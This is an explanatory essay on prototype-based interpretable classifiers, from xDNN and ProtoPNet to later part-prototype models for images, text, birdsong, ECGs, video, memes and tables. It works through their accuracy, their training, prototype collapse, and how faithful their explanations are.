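In 2019, Angelov and Soares reported that their xDNN classifier reached 75.41% accuracy on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, and called it a world record. The best competitor in their table had 74.2%. On 4,656 frames of road scenes, xDNN classified 99.59% correctly and an ordinary VGG-16 network 99.51%, a difference of about four frames. These results are now dated, but they showed that a classifier that compares whole images could be as accurate as the standard networks of its day.

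Later results suggest that the embedding matters more than anything done with the prototypes. Angelov and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10, with and without *finetuning* (further training on that dataset). Without finetuning, prototypes reached at best 75.9% accuracy in the embedding space of VGG-16 and 95.6% in that of ViT. Finetuning raised VGG-16 by 16.6 points and ViT by only 2.9.

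From this they conclude that one can often skip finetuning. Doing so cut the training time for ViT on CIFAR-10 from about four and a half hours to 15 minutes. But the loss in accuracy isn't always small. On CIFAR-100, ViT with averaged prototypes scored 79.1% without finetuning and 90.5% with it.

The choice of prototypes still matters when the embedding is weak. With embeddings from ResNet-101, an older network, and roughly 120 prototypes for all of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.1% with random training images, 88.1% with xDNN's selection and 90.2% with k-means. So xDNN's procedure finds useful prototypes despite its odd admission rule.

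After finetuning, the same three selections scored 95.5%, 95.5% and 95.6%, and the network's own output scored 95.6%. Angelov and colleagues attribute this to finetuning, which draws images of the same class together and separates them from other classes. Almost any image can then represent its class. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are well chosen, and the prototype shown may have matched only slightly better than many others that would have given the same label.

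Another advantage of keeping the network fixed is that a new class needs only new prototypes. When Angelov and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time, the model with ViT-L ended at 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method they cite. Much of that lead may again come from the embedding, since the same procedure with ResNet-50 ended at 64.2%.

### Birds with coloured squares

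Angelov and colleagues used photographs of five bird species to test how prototypes cope with *confounders*, misleading cues like the garden feeder. The training images of three species had coloured squares painted in, so that every crested auklet, for example, had a blue one. The test images had no squares, so a model that relied on them would fail.

The table gives F1 scores for ViT. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the photographs of a species and most of its identifications of that species are right.

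| Model | Original training images | Training images with squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, finetuned | 93.9 | 69.1 |
| Averaged prototypes, finetuned | 92.9 | 66.6 |
| Real-image prototypes, finetuned | 92.8 | 74.0 |
| Averaged prototypes, not finetuned | 90.7 | 80.7 |
| Real-image prototypes, not finetuned | 88.6 | 82.9 |

With the squares in the training images, the models without finetuning did clearly better. The missing finetuning seems to be the reason, rather than the prototypes, because finetuned models with prototypes were affected about as badly as the ordinary network. The real-image version did a little better, but the margins of error over five runs overlap. Separating the two causes would require an ordinary classifier on top of the unchanged network, which the comparison doesn't include. The advantage also depends on the network. With VGG-16 and real-image prototypes,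 the finetuned model scored 71.0 and the model without finetuning scored 64.1.

The finetuned model classified one test photograph of a black-footed albatross as a sooty albatross, a similar species whose training images had no squares. It displayed three pictures of sooty albatrosses as its reasons. To a birdwatcher, this would look like an understandable confusion between two dark seabirds, and nothing in the three pictures points to the squares.

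The model without finetuning classified the same bird correctly, but by a narrow margin. Its nearest prototype was a black-footed albatross at a distance of 39.120, and the next was a sooty albatross at 39.138. The most distant prototype shown, a groove-billed ani (a black bird of the cuckoo family), was only slightly farther away at 39.925. A user who sees only the nearest prototype can't tell a decision this close from a clear one. Showing the distances helps, provided the user knows what a normal distance is. For a correctly labelled ship from CIFAR-10, the distances ran from 28.1 for the nearest prototype to 53.0 for the farthest.

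## How can a model decide by comparing parts?

A birdwatcher could not tell from the three sooty albatrosses shown for the misclassified photograph what the four pictures had in common. A model that compares parts narrows down the possible similarities, because each of its scores belongs to one place in the photograph. Chen and colleagues call their part-prototype model ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", and most later models of this kind are modifications of it.

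### From patches to a species

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network without its final classifying layers. This network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings, each describing roughly the patch at its position. The model also has 2,000 prototypical parts, ten for each of the 200 species, and each part is an embedding of the same length.

For every part, the model computes the squared distance *d*² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score,

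$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two embeddings are identical. With *ε* = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100 = 4.61. An exact match scores 9.21, and the woodpecker head that scored 6.499 would be at a squared distance of about 0.0014.

The model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, as a measure of how strongly the part is present somewhere in the photograph. Suppose it knows just two species, with a head and a wing for each:

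| Prototypical part | *d*² to the best patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Downy woodpecker, head | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Downy woodpecker, wing | 2 | 0.41 |

If each part counts fully for its own species and not at all for the other, the red-bellied woodpecker gets 4.61 + 1.10 = 5.71 and the downy woodpecker gets 1.10 + 0.41 = 1.51. The model picks the species with the higher total, which is the red-bellied woodpecker.

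At the start of training, though, a part has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so looking like a downy woodpecker counts against being a red-bellied one. With these weights, the totals are about 4.95 and −1.35. Later in training, a penalty pushes the negative weights towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations of the form "it is this species because it isn't that one". The original method doesn't constrain the weights to be positive, so small negative weights can remain, although *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, describes them as constrained to be positive.

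### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the weights stay at 1 and −0.5 while the image network and the prototypical parts change together. The training objective penalises wrong labels, pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a part of the correct species, and pushes all its patches away from the parts of other species.

The second stage, *projection*, replaces each part's embedding with that of the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same species. The picture shown to the user then exactly matches the embedding used in the comparison, which xDNN's averaging didn't ensure. The third stage adjusts only the weights, so it doesn't change this match. Training can repeat the three stages.

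Projection moves the parts, so it could change the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that it can't do so for a correctly labelled photograph if the parts move only a little and the right species leads by a wide enough margin. With *m* parts per species, projection can lower the right total, or raise a wrong one, by at most

$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where *δ* is between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the parts move. The product inside the logarithm is always between 2 and 2.25, so for ten parts *Δ* is between 6.9 and 8.1. The lead has to be twice that, at least 13.9 points. The proof also assumes weights of exactly 1 and 0. With only two parts per species, as in the two-species example, the required lead is at most about 3.2 points, and the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 4.2 exceeds it.

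To draw a part, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and puts a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. This does not guarantee that the rectangle is in the right place.

### What the successors changed

Many warblers have a yellow breast, but ProtoPNet has to learn that part separately for each species. It may not learn it at all, because the training objective penalises any part that also appears in other species. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) describes *ProtoPool*, which lets species share parts. It has a pool of 202 parts for all 200 species. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot takes one part from the pool, so a part serves about ten species on average.

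Training makes small adjustments, so it can't directly make an all-or-nothing choice of part. Instead, each slot starts with a probability of about 0.005 for every part in the pool, and training gradually concentrates the probability until one part has nearly all of it. A penalty discourages assigning the same part to two slots of the same species. Projection then uses the nearest patch from any of the species that share the part.

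ProtoPool also subtracts a part's average score over all patches from its highest score. A part that shows plain sky might score 5.0 at best and 4.8 on average, which leaves 0.2. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, a black-and-white striped wing scored 6.10 at best and 0.52 on average, which leaves 5.58. The subtraction favours parts that match one small area over parts that match the background.

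*ProtoTree* replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one prototypical part is present, and the results determine the path to a species. What one part indicates can therefore depend on another, so a barred back can point to one species if the crown is red and a different one if it isn't. ProtoPNet's sum can't represent this dependence because it adds a separate score for each part, just as separate scores for "not" and "bad" couldn't explain "not bad".

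Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path through the tree may consist entirely of absent features. The tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, though many other birds lack these features too. Field guides also use absent features, so I would not count every "no" against the tree, but a path with nothing else gives a birdwatcher very little information.

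*PIP-Net* adds up evidence from a small number of parts and, as Elhadri and colleagues describe it, can abstain if it finds no confident match. ProtoPNet, by contrast, always outputs a species, even for a photograph of a car, because it converts its totals into probabilities that add up to 1. PIP-Net learns its parts partly without labels, with an objective that encourages each part to keep the same meaning across images. But it loses the benefit of projection, because its parts may not correspond to any real training patch, according to Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) in *ProtoQuant*.

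*Deformable ProtoPNet* handles changes in pose by letting its parts deform spatially to fit the image. When a bird turns its head, it has the same parts in a different layout, which a rigid template would miss.

### Ten parts that are really one

A species' prototypical parts can repeat one another. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten parts are nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten were background. Chen and colleagues can remove many background parts automatically by checking whether the patches nearest to a part come from a mixture of species, but this check doesn't catch repeated wing patterns.

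Such *prototype collapse* makes the explanation misleading as well as repetitive. If each of the six wings scored 4.61, together they would add 27.7 points, and the user would see one piece of evidence presented as six.

Part of the cause is ProtoPNet's training objective. The term that pulls patches towards parts is already small once one patch is close to one part, so it does not push the other nine to differ. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a more general cause, *neural collapse*. Late in training, ordinary classification objectives tend to squeeze all the embeddings of a class towards one point, and prototypes that follow them end up together. This explains why mild penalties for similarity often fail. Jia and colleagues call the result a geometric inevitability, which seems too strong, since their argument concerns the limit of endless training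 and real training stops earlier.

Their own model, *Adaptive Manifold Prototypes* (AMP), makes identical parts impossible by requiring the parts of a species to be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Mathematicians call the set of all such arrangements a *Stiefel manifold*. Each training step may spoil the right angles, so AMP restores them afterward. To score a patch against a part, AMP measures how far the patch's embedding extends along that direction and squares the result. It takes the highest value over all patches and multiplies it by a learned weight. Parts whose weight falls to 0 drop out, and most bird photographs end up with three active parts.

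Keeping the directions at right angles isn't enough to make them match recognisable parts, such as a head and a wing. For example, an embedding of two numbers, (3, 4), has squared lengths of 9 and 16 along the two axes, which add up to 25. If we turn the axes until one points straight at (3, 4), the squared lengths become 25 and 0, and the sum is still 25. Training for the right label therefore does little to favour axes that a person would recognise. Two directions at right angles can also both respond most strongly to the bird's head. To address these problems, AMP adds two more penalties, one for responses that spread over the photograph and one for parts that respond in the same place.

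With a ResNet-50 network, AMP labelled 88.4% of bird photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 85.2% without the right-angle constraint, but by only 0.3 percentage points without the overlap penalty.

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) fix the prototypes instead of training them. Each species has five fixed axes, 1,000 in total for the birds, and the network learns to use them. At each position in the photograph, the values on all the axes must add up to 1, so one patch can't strongly support two parts. The model keeps the highest value on each axis across the photograph, rescales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with one reference direction per species.

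That reference has the same value, 1/√5 = 0.447, on each of the species' five axes. A photograph with all its evidence on one axis has a similarity of 0.447 to the reference, and one with its evidence spread evenly over the five has a similarity of 1. OPAL therefore rewards the network for finding five different pieces of evidence. It trains in a single stage, using only the ordinary classification objective. Two of its parts could still settle on neighbouring patches of the same wing.

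Lin and Wright instead give each of a species' ten parts its own *attention head*, a component that produces its own version of the patch embeddings by combining information across the photograph. Each part is compared only with the output of its own head. They measure diversity with a score that rises when parts overlap less and spread more evenly over the bird. ProtoPNet scored 0.152. Their model scored 0.277, or 0.427 when they also used masks of the bird's outline to penalise matches in the background. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the masks, although the paper emphasises the architecture.

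AMP and OPAL gain diversity, but their link to real pictures is looser. If real patches replaced AMP's directions, the directions would no longer be at right angles, so AMP searches for a training patch that responds strongly to each direction and displays it as an illustration. OPAL's pictures are also examples of what activates an axis. Chen and colleagues criticised ordinary networks for this kind of picture because it plays no part in the computation. The scores in AMP and OPAL are still part of the computation, so the criticism applies only to the pictures, which are the "that" in "this looks like that".

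### Parts for a model that already exists

All of these models train or retrain the image network, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't help someone who already has a good one. *ProtoQuant*, by Janusz and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and learns a *codebook*, a fixed-size list of embeddings, called codes, that serve as prototypical parts. It assigns each patch to the code whose direction is most similar, and training moves each code towards its assigned patches. A new final layer then scores how strongly each code is present and adds up the scores using non-negative weights.

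Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data. The codes do lie among the embeddings of real patches, but the training rule draws each code towards an average, so this grounding is weaker than the grounding that ProtoPNet's projection provides.

The larger problem is the number of parts. On the bird photographs, ProtoQuant reached 87.76% accuracy when each species could use the full codebook, but only 67.21% when each species was limited to the ten codes with the largest weights. In an unchanged network, the useful information is apparently spread across many codes, so showing only the top three leaves out much of what the model relied on. Further training brought the ten-code version back up to 86.07%, and that version seems the better choice for anyone who intends to read the explanations.

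*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the trained classifier's answers. It rotates the axes of the network's embedding so that each axis responds to one visual pattern, then rotates the classifier's weights by the same amount. Suppose the embedding is (3, 4) and the weights for a species are (2, 1), so the total is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. On the rotated axes, the embedding is (5, 0) and the weights are (2, −1), so the total is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10. The same trick caused trouble for AMP, but it is useful here because it can't change the label.

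ProDG then illustrates the patterns with generated pictures instead of training photographs, which a hospital, for instance, might not be allowed to share. It adjusts an image generator's text input until the generated pictures activate one axis much more than the others. For each axis, the text input starts as the name of the category whose generated pictures suit that axis best.

The algebra guarantees labels identical to the original model's, which Borycki and colleagues describe as absolute faithfulness to the original predictions. However, a generated picture may not show what the axis responded to in the user's photograph. They acknowledge that the generator may fail on patterns it hasn't learned to draw, so a hospital would need a generator suited to medical images.

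*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole image as a set of parts. It uses DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, and leaves it unchanged. DisParQ chooses at most 16 parts for an image from a bank of 1,024 and assigns every position in the image to exactly one of the chosen parts. It also records how each part looks in that image. For a dog's nose, it takes the average embedding of the region, subtracts the embedding of the general "nose" part, and stores the difference as an entry from a limited list of appearances.

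A *decoder*, here a small neural network, then has to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the map of parts and their appearances. If it succeeds, the map and appearances have kept most of the information in that summary. An ordinary classifier can use the reproduced summary to label the image. People don't need to label, name or mark the parts.

### How accurate are they?

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six image networks on CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each cropped to the bird. It was more accurate than the ordinary network with two of them and less accurate with four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding up the totals of three ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of parts to read.

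The table compares newer models with a *black box*, an ordinary classifier built on the same network but without prototypes. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 general categories.

| Model | Image network | Data | With parts (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | ResNet-50 | Birds | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Birds | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Birds | 87.6 | 88.4 |
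| ProDG | ResNet-50 | Birds | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| ProDG | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| DisParQ | DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.4 |

On four collections of closely related categories, including the birds, DisParQ stayed within 2.2 points of DINOv2.

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the papers report different black-box accuracies for ResNet-50 on the same bird collection: 72.6% in OPAL, 78.7% in ProDG, 84.5% in ProtoQuant and 85.1% in AMP. This 12.5-point spread is far larger than any difference within a row. Some of it comes from differences in preparing the images and network. For example, Jia and colleagues crop the photographs to the bird, use larger images and start from a network already trained on iNaturalist, a huge collection of wildlife photographs.

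Whether a part-based model beats a black box can depend on the choice of baseline. OPAL's 85.6% accuracy beats the 84.2% of its own ConvNeXt-Tiny black box, but Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from a ConvNeXt-Tiny black box. AMP beats the plain ResNet-50, but not the best specialised black box in the same comparison, which reached 89.2%. These results don't establish that using parts improves accuracy. They do show that the loss in accuracy is now small, often a point or less on birds, and that it no longer has to be large on ImageNet, where an earlier method, InfoDisent, lost 13 points with ResNet-50.

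### What gets lost between the parts

ProtoPNet keeps the best score for each part and discards where it occurred, so unlike a birdwatcher, it ignores how the parts are arranged. Shuffling the 49 patch embeddings of the woodpecker photograph would leave every total the same, even if the wing ended up above the head. The model also can't count parts, because one white wing bar and two white wing bars give the same highest score. In a photograph of two birds, the head of one and the wing of the other can add up to a high total for a species that neither bird belongs to.

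In practice the loss is smaller than this, because the embeddings aren't purely local. An image network's layers mix information from neighbouring areas before any comparison, and in a transformer such as DINOv2, each patch can draw on the whole image. Shuffling the photograph itself would therefore change the embeddings and probably the scores. But this mixing helps the model choose the right label more than it helps explain the choice, because a user who sees a small rectangle around the head can't tell that the tree trunk below it contributed to the score.

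Larger parts would preserve some of the arrangement. ProtoPNet's design allows a part to cover a block of patches, such as 2 by 2, which would have to match in the right order, but Chen and colleagues used single patches in their experiments. Larger blocks are more sensitive to pose, and the flexible parts of Deformable ProtoPNet help with this. ProtoTree takes combinations of parts into account, but it tests whether parts are present, not where they are.

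DisParQ restores most of the information about how parts are arranged, because its decoder receives each part's position as well as its identity. In principle, it can distinguish a head above a wing from a head below one, and two wing bars from one. But the decoder is a transformer, so nobody can do its calculation on the 16 parts by hand, whereas a birdwatcher can reproduce ProtoPNet's total by adding 4.61 and 1.10.

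## What is compared in text, sound, video and mixed media?

Most part-prototype models work on photographs. Of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 concern images, four concern sequences and two concern text. Graphs, sound, video, vision-language data and multimodal data have one paper each. The survey includes only papers that cite ProtoPNet and appeared in one of 17 venues, so the real share of other media is probably somewhat higher. For example, the film-review and bird-sound models described below appeared in other venues.

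A patch cut from a photograph is still a picture that anyone can look at, but for other media a designer has to decide what counts as a piece and how to present it. Elhadri and colleagues find that only image researchers have a reasonably concrete definition. For text, they point to a proposal from linguistics that a prototypical sentence is affirmative, declarative and in the active voice. That would exclude "the movie is not that bad", which any classifier of film reviews has to handle.

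### Words, spans, sentences and whole reviews

A text model can compare units of several sizes, and each size has its own drawback. The table uses a one-sentence example from *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025), imagined here as part of a longer review.

| Unit | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "predictable" | It would be praise in a review of a train service |
| Span | "the plot was too predictable" | The model has to find where the span begins and ends |
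| Sentence | "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable" | Praise and criticism end up in one embedding |
| Whole review | This sentence and all the others | A match doesn't show which sentence mattered |

Early text models compared large units of text. ProSeNet (2019) compares a whole text with its prototypes. ProtoryNet (2023) compares one sentence at a time and follows the "trajectory", the order in which the sentences match different prototypes.

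ProtoLens cuts a review into spans, which are short runs of words (five words worked best), and uses MPNet, a trained language model, to turn each span into an embedding. It then compares a prototype with every span by calculating their *cosine similarity*. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The result is a series of similarity values along the review, which are higher where the text resembles the prototype. A small neural network converts this series into several bell curves, each with a weight, a centre *μ* and a width *σ*. ProtoLens picks the curve with the largest weight and extracts the text from *μ* − *σ* to *μ* + *σ*. For example, if the centre were at the 12th run and the width were 2, the span would cover runs 10 to 14.

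ProtoLens embeds this span and compares it with the prototype again. After doing the same for every prototype, it multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

In one negative film review, these were the main matches:

| Span in the review | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "problems with this film: 1 cheap special effects" | 0.657 | −0.956 | −0.63 |
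| "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" | 0.676 | −0.809 | −0.55 |
| "there was no character development" | 0.664 | −0.756 | −0.50 |

The model correctly labelled the review as negative. The products only roughly indicate each span's contribution, because the formula also rescales the similarities. Two of the spans are obvious complaints, but someone who loved the film could also have written "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". According to Wei and Zhu, the matching prototype represents frustration. Someone who sees only the span would have to infer that from the negative weight.

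The published formulas don't make clear how the model learns where to put a span. In the formula for fitting the bell curves, *μ* is a similarity, which can't exceed 1, but in the next step it is a position in the text. The released code may resolve this.

ProtoLens's prototypes are also less closely tied to real examples than those of ProtoPNet, whose projection step replaces each prototype with an actual patch. During training, ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average of the three most similar sentences from a preselected set, so the sentences it shows users are only neighbours of the prototype. It shows whole sentences but compares them with spans of the review.

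ProtoLens was the most accurate model on all seven text collections in the study. On film reviews it scored 90.3%, compared with 87.1% for ProtoryNet, 86.3% for ProSeNet and 84.6% for MPNet, a black box without prototypes. But a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, scored 87.7%. This makes MPNet a weak baseline on film reviews, so I wouldn't conclude that prototypes improve accuracy. The other collections give better evidence about whether prototypes reduce accuracy. MPNet scored 95.0% on Yelp reviews and 96.1% on hotel reviews, and ProtoLens scored slightly higher on both.

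### Birdsong as a picture

Methods for image models can often be applied to sound by converting a recording into a *spectrogram*, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) adapts ProtoPNet to birdsong this way. Each prototypical part is a patch of a spectrogram, which might show one phrase of a song. Ornithologists can look at the patch, or listen to it after software turns it back into sound.

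Whole recordings of birdsong would make poor prototypes because several birds often sing at once, over insects and wind. The Amazon rainforest alone has about 1,300 bird species. If a model paired two rainforest recordings, nobody could tell which of the overlapping sounds it had matched.

Since a recording can contain several species, the model gives each one a separate probability. The total for a species starts at −2, and each of its prototypical parts adds its best cosine similarity times a nonnegative weight. If nothing matches, the total stays at −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. The weights all start at 1. With those weights, if a species has five parts and one matches at 0.9 while the others score 0, the total is −1.1 and the probability is 25%. If all five match at 0.9, the total is 2.5 and the probability is 92%.

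But the five parts may represent different sounds, such as a song, an alarm call and a regional dialect, and a short recording may contain only one of them. Training therefore has to adjust the weights so that one good match is enough.

AudioProtoPNet was trained on more than 6,800 hours of sound covering 9,734 species. On seven test collections, it had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for Perch, the leading black-box model at the time. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random recording containing a species above a random one without it. Perch was developed separately, so the difference doesn't measure what the prototypes contributed.

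The parts can also reveal gaps in what the model has learned. The training labels give the species but not the type of sound. If all five parts for a woodpecker were drumming, an ornithologist would have reason to doubt that the model recognises the bird's calls.

ProtoPNet takes the best match from anywhere in the picture, which suits photographs better than sound because a bird's head can be anywhere in a photograph. In a spectrogram, moving a pattern up raises its pitch, and the same pattern at a higher pitch may come from another species. The network can learn to include pitch in its embeddings, but taking the best match doesn't ensure this.

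### Heartbeats and other signals

For a sensor reading over time, a natural unit of comparison is a stretch of the curve. *P2ExNet* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) shows a prototype stretch by drawing it into the new curve in place of the stretch it matched. If the curve records pen movements, the software can redraw the letter with the prototype's stroke in it.

The model can also classify the altered curve, which provides a test of the prototypes. On FordA, a collection of curves with 500 readings each, Mercier and colleagues replaced about half of each curve with the best-matching prototype, and 99.9% of the labels stayed the same. When they replaced slightly less of each curve with a prototype from another class, only 23.1% did. The prototypes therefore carry information about their class. A replacement can also leave a sudden jump where the pieces meet, and in one case the model wrongly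 classified such a jump as an anomaly.

P2ExNet was more accurate than a matching network without prototypes on four datasets and less accurate on four, with differences from −6 to +7 points.

*Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) describes a model for several signals recorded together and maps the model's prototypes back to patterns in the signals, a link it calls "direct and lossless". But each prototype is the centre of a cluster of embeddings, and the embedding of a real stretch of signal will usually only be close to that centre.

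Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are a harder test because few people can read them and expert labels are expensive. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns its prototypes before using any labels. It describes each ECG by its similarities to 1,000 prototypes, and training makes these descriptions similar for two ECGs from the same patient and different for ECGs from different patients.

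The next step assigns prototypes to diagnoses. Suppose a prototype has an average similarity of 0.6 to ECGs with a certain diagnosis and 0.4 to those without it, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups. Its score for that diagnosis is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 2. An algorithm then gives every diagnosis 14 prototypes, using each at most once, to maximize the total score. Finally, a projection step like ProtoPNet's replaces each prototype with the most similar segment from a real ECG that has the diagnosis.

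A doctor sees a one-second segment of an earlier patient's ECG next to the new ECG. At 60 beats per minute, the segment covers a single heartbeat, so it can show an abnormal shape but not an irregular rhythm, which only appears over several beats. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding longer segments.

They also asked seven final-year medical students to rate the prototypes on 20 ECGs covering four diagnoses. The comparison model had learned its prototypes directly from labelled ECGs.

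| Question | ProtoSSL: rated good (%) | Prototypes learned from labels: rated good (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prototype a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4 | 66.4 |
| Does it convincingly match the new ECG? | 82.9 | 67.9 |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the smallest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven students favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. The model they liked less was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.900 on this dataset compared with 0.881 for the version of ProtoSSL in the study. So the prototypes that classify best may not be the ones people find most typical.

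The study included only ECGs that both models had classified correctly. A convincing match would be harmful if it accompanied a wrong diagnosis, and the ratings can't show how often that happens.

Learning prototypes without labels also reduces labelling work. On two datasets, ProtoSSL fine-tuned on about 4,000 labelled ECGs did as well as a model that learned its prototypes through labelled pretraining and then used more than 64,000. On audio recordings, fine-tuned ProtoSSL beat prototypes learned directly from labels at identifying speakers and everyday sounds, but not at recognising emotions.

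### Video: patches that last

In video, a patch can cover a small area of the picture over a short time. *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (2020) uses such patches to detect faces that software has altered. Its model, DPNet, extends ProtoPNet with prototypes that each correspond to a patch of this kind. The duration matters because a fake can look flawless in every frame while the edge of the mouth flickers from one frame to the next.

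After training, DPNet checks the sequence of matches with *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and duration. For example, a statement could require one prototype to stay active until another appears. ProtoPNet can't be checked this way because it keeps only the best score for each part.

*Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (2023) describes a model that recognises actions in 16-frame clips using prototypes at three levels. For a clip of someone drying their hair, the levels are "human-object interaction", "self-grooming" and "blow dry". When the most specific label is wrong, the broader levels can show whether the model recognised the right kind of action. An ordinary video network reached 83.3% accuracy and a version of ProtoPNet reached 78.3%. The three-level model made up a significant part of the difference.

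Its explanations show single frames from the training videos, so the user sees less than the model compared. A still of a hand holding a hair dryer doesn't show whether the hand is moving. Playing all 16 frames would solve this and take little more than half a second at normal speed.

### Memes and talking faces

A meme combines a picture with a caption, and either can be harmless on its own. In *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) used xDNN to detect hateful and misogynous memes. xDNN labels an item by its most similar whole-item prototype. They took one embedding of the picture from CLIP, a network trained on images with their descriptions, and one of the caption from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. They joined these two lists of numbers into one embedding for the whole meme.

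The squared distance between two joined embeddings is the squared distance between the pictures plus the squared distance between the captions. Suppose a new meme has these squared distances to two prototypes:

| Prototype | Picture | Caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hateful | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B, harmless | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The model would label the meme as hateful because it is closer to A overall, although its caption is much more like B's. A moderator who sees only A can't tell that the picture determined the label. Showing separate distances for the picture and the caption would help, but the explanation would no longer be fully holistic, because it would attribute the label partly to each.

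The study also tested an ordinary neural classifier on the same embeddings and retrieved similar training memes as post-hoc explanations. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | xDNN, caption only | xDNN, picture only | xDNN, both | Neural classifier, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous or not | 0.543 | 0.642 | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Type of misogyny | 0.534 | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| Hateful or not | 0.445 | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.583 |

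Adding the caption to the picture hardly helped xDNN, possibly because CLIP already picks up some of the text printed in the image, as Thakur and colleagues point out. On hateful memes, xDNN scored 0.541, barely better than guessing, which would score about 0.5 because half of the memes are hateful. The neural classifier did better on every task, but it doesn't use the memes it displays to make its decision.

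*Multimodal prototypical network for interpretable sentiment classification* (Song, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents MMPNet, which classifies a speaker's opinion in a video as positive or negative. It has separate prototypes for the picture, the words and the sound of the voice, and compares them with short segments of the recording. It also has joint prototypes for combinations of the three, such as friendly words in an irritated voice. The similarities to both kinds of prototype determine the label. On two standard datasets, MMPNet was more accurate than earlier methods by 2.9% and 1.6%.

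But people cannot view these prototypes directly. Elhadri and colleagues note that each one encodes a pattern across several media and over time, which cannot be converted back into a picture, a sentence or a sound. MMPNet instead ranks the segments of the recording by their contribution, for example "3 > 2 > 4 > 1" for the picture. This shows which moments mattered but not what they resembled, so the explanation is close to a feature attribution, even though the model itself compares prototypes.

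Mixed media don't always cause this problem. Elhadri and colleagues mention a model for Alzheimer's disease that combines brain scans with the patient's age and keeps a separate set of prototypes for each. A doctor can examine both kinds directly, since one is a patch of a scan and the other is an age.

### A row of 500 columns

Although every column in a table has a name, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that whole-item prototypes can be harder to use for tables than for images. People recognise the contents of a million-pixel photograph at once, but they have to read a row of 500 columns one value at a time, and soon have more values than they can keep in mind. To compare a loan applicant with a similar earlier one, they would have to read 1,000 values.

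By the same argument, text and sound lie between images and tables. A long review takes minutes to read and a ten-second recording takes ten seconds to hear, so comparing short spans of text or sound saves the user more effort than comparing image patches does.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also recommend prototypical parts for tables, where a part would be a small group of columns with a range of values for each. In their example, an area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of at most 2 km from the city centre and a construction year of 2020 or later together describe a luxury property. A meaningless group, such as a range of applicant numbers combined with a time of day, would alert the user to a shortcut.

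They know of no model that can find such parts by itself across different kinds of tables. An image network can cut out neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. Tables also mix numbers with categories, so it isn't obvious how to measure distance.

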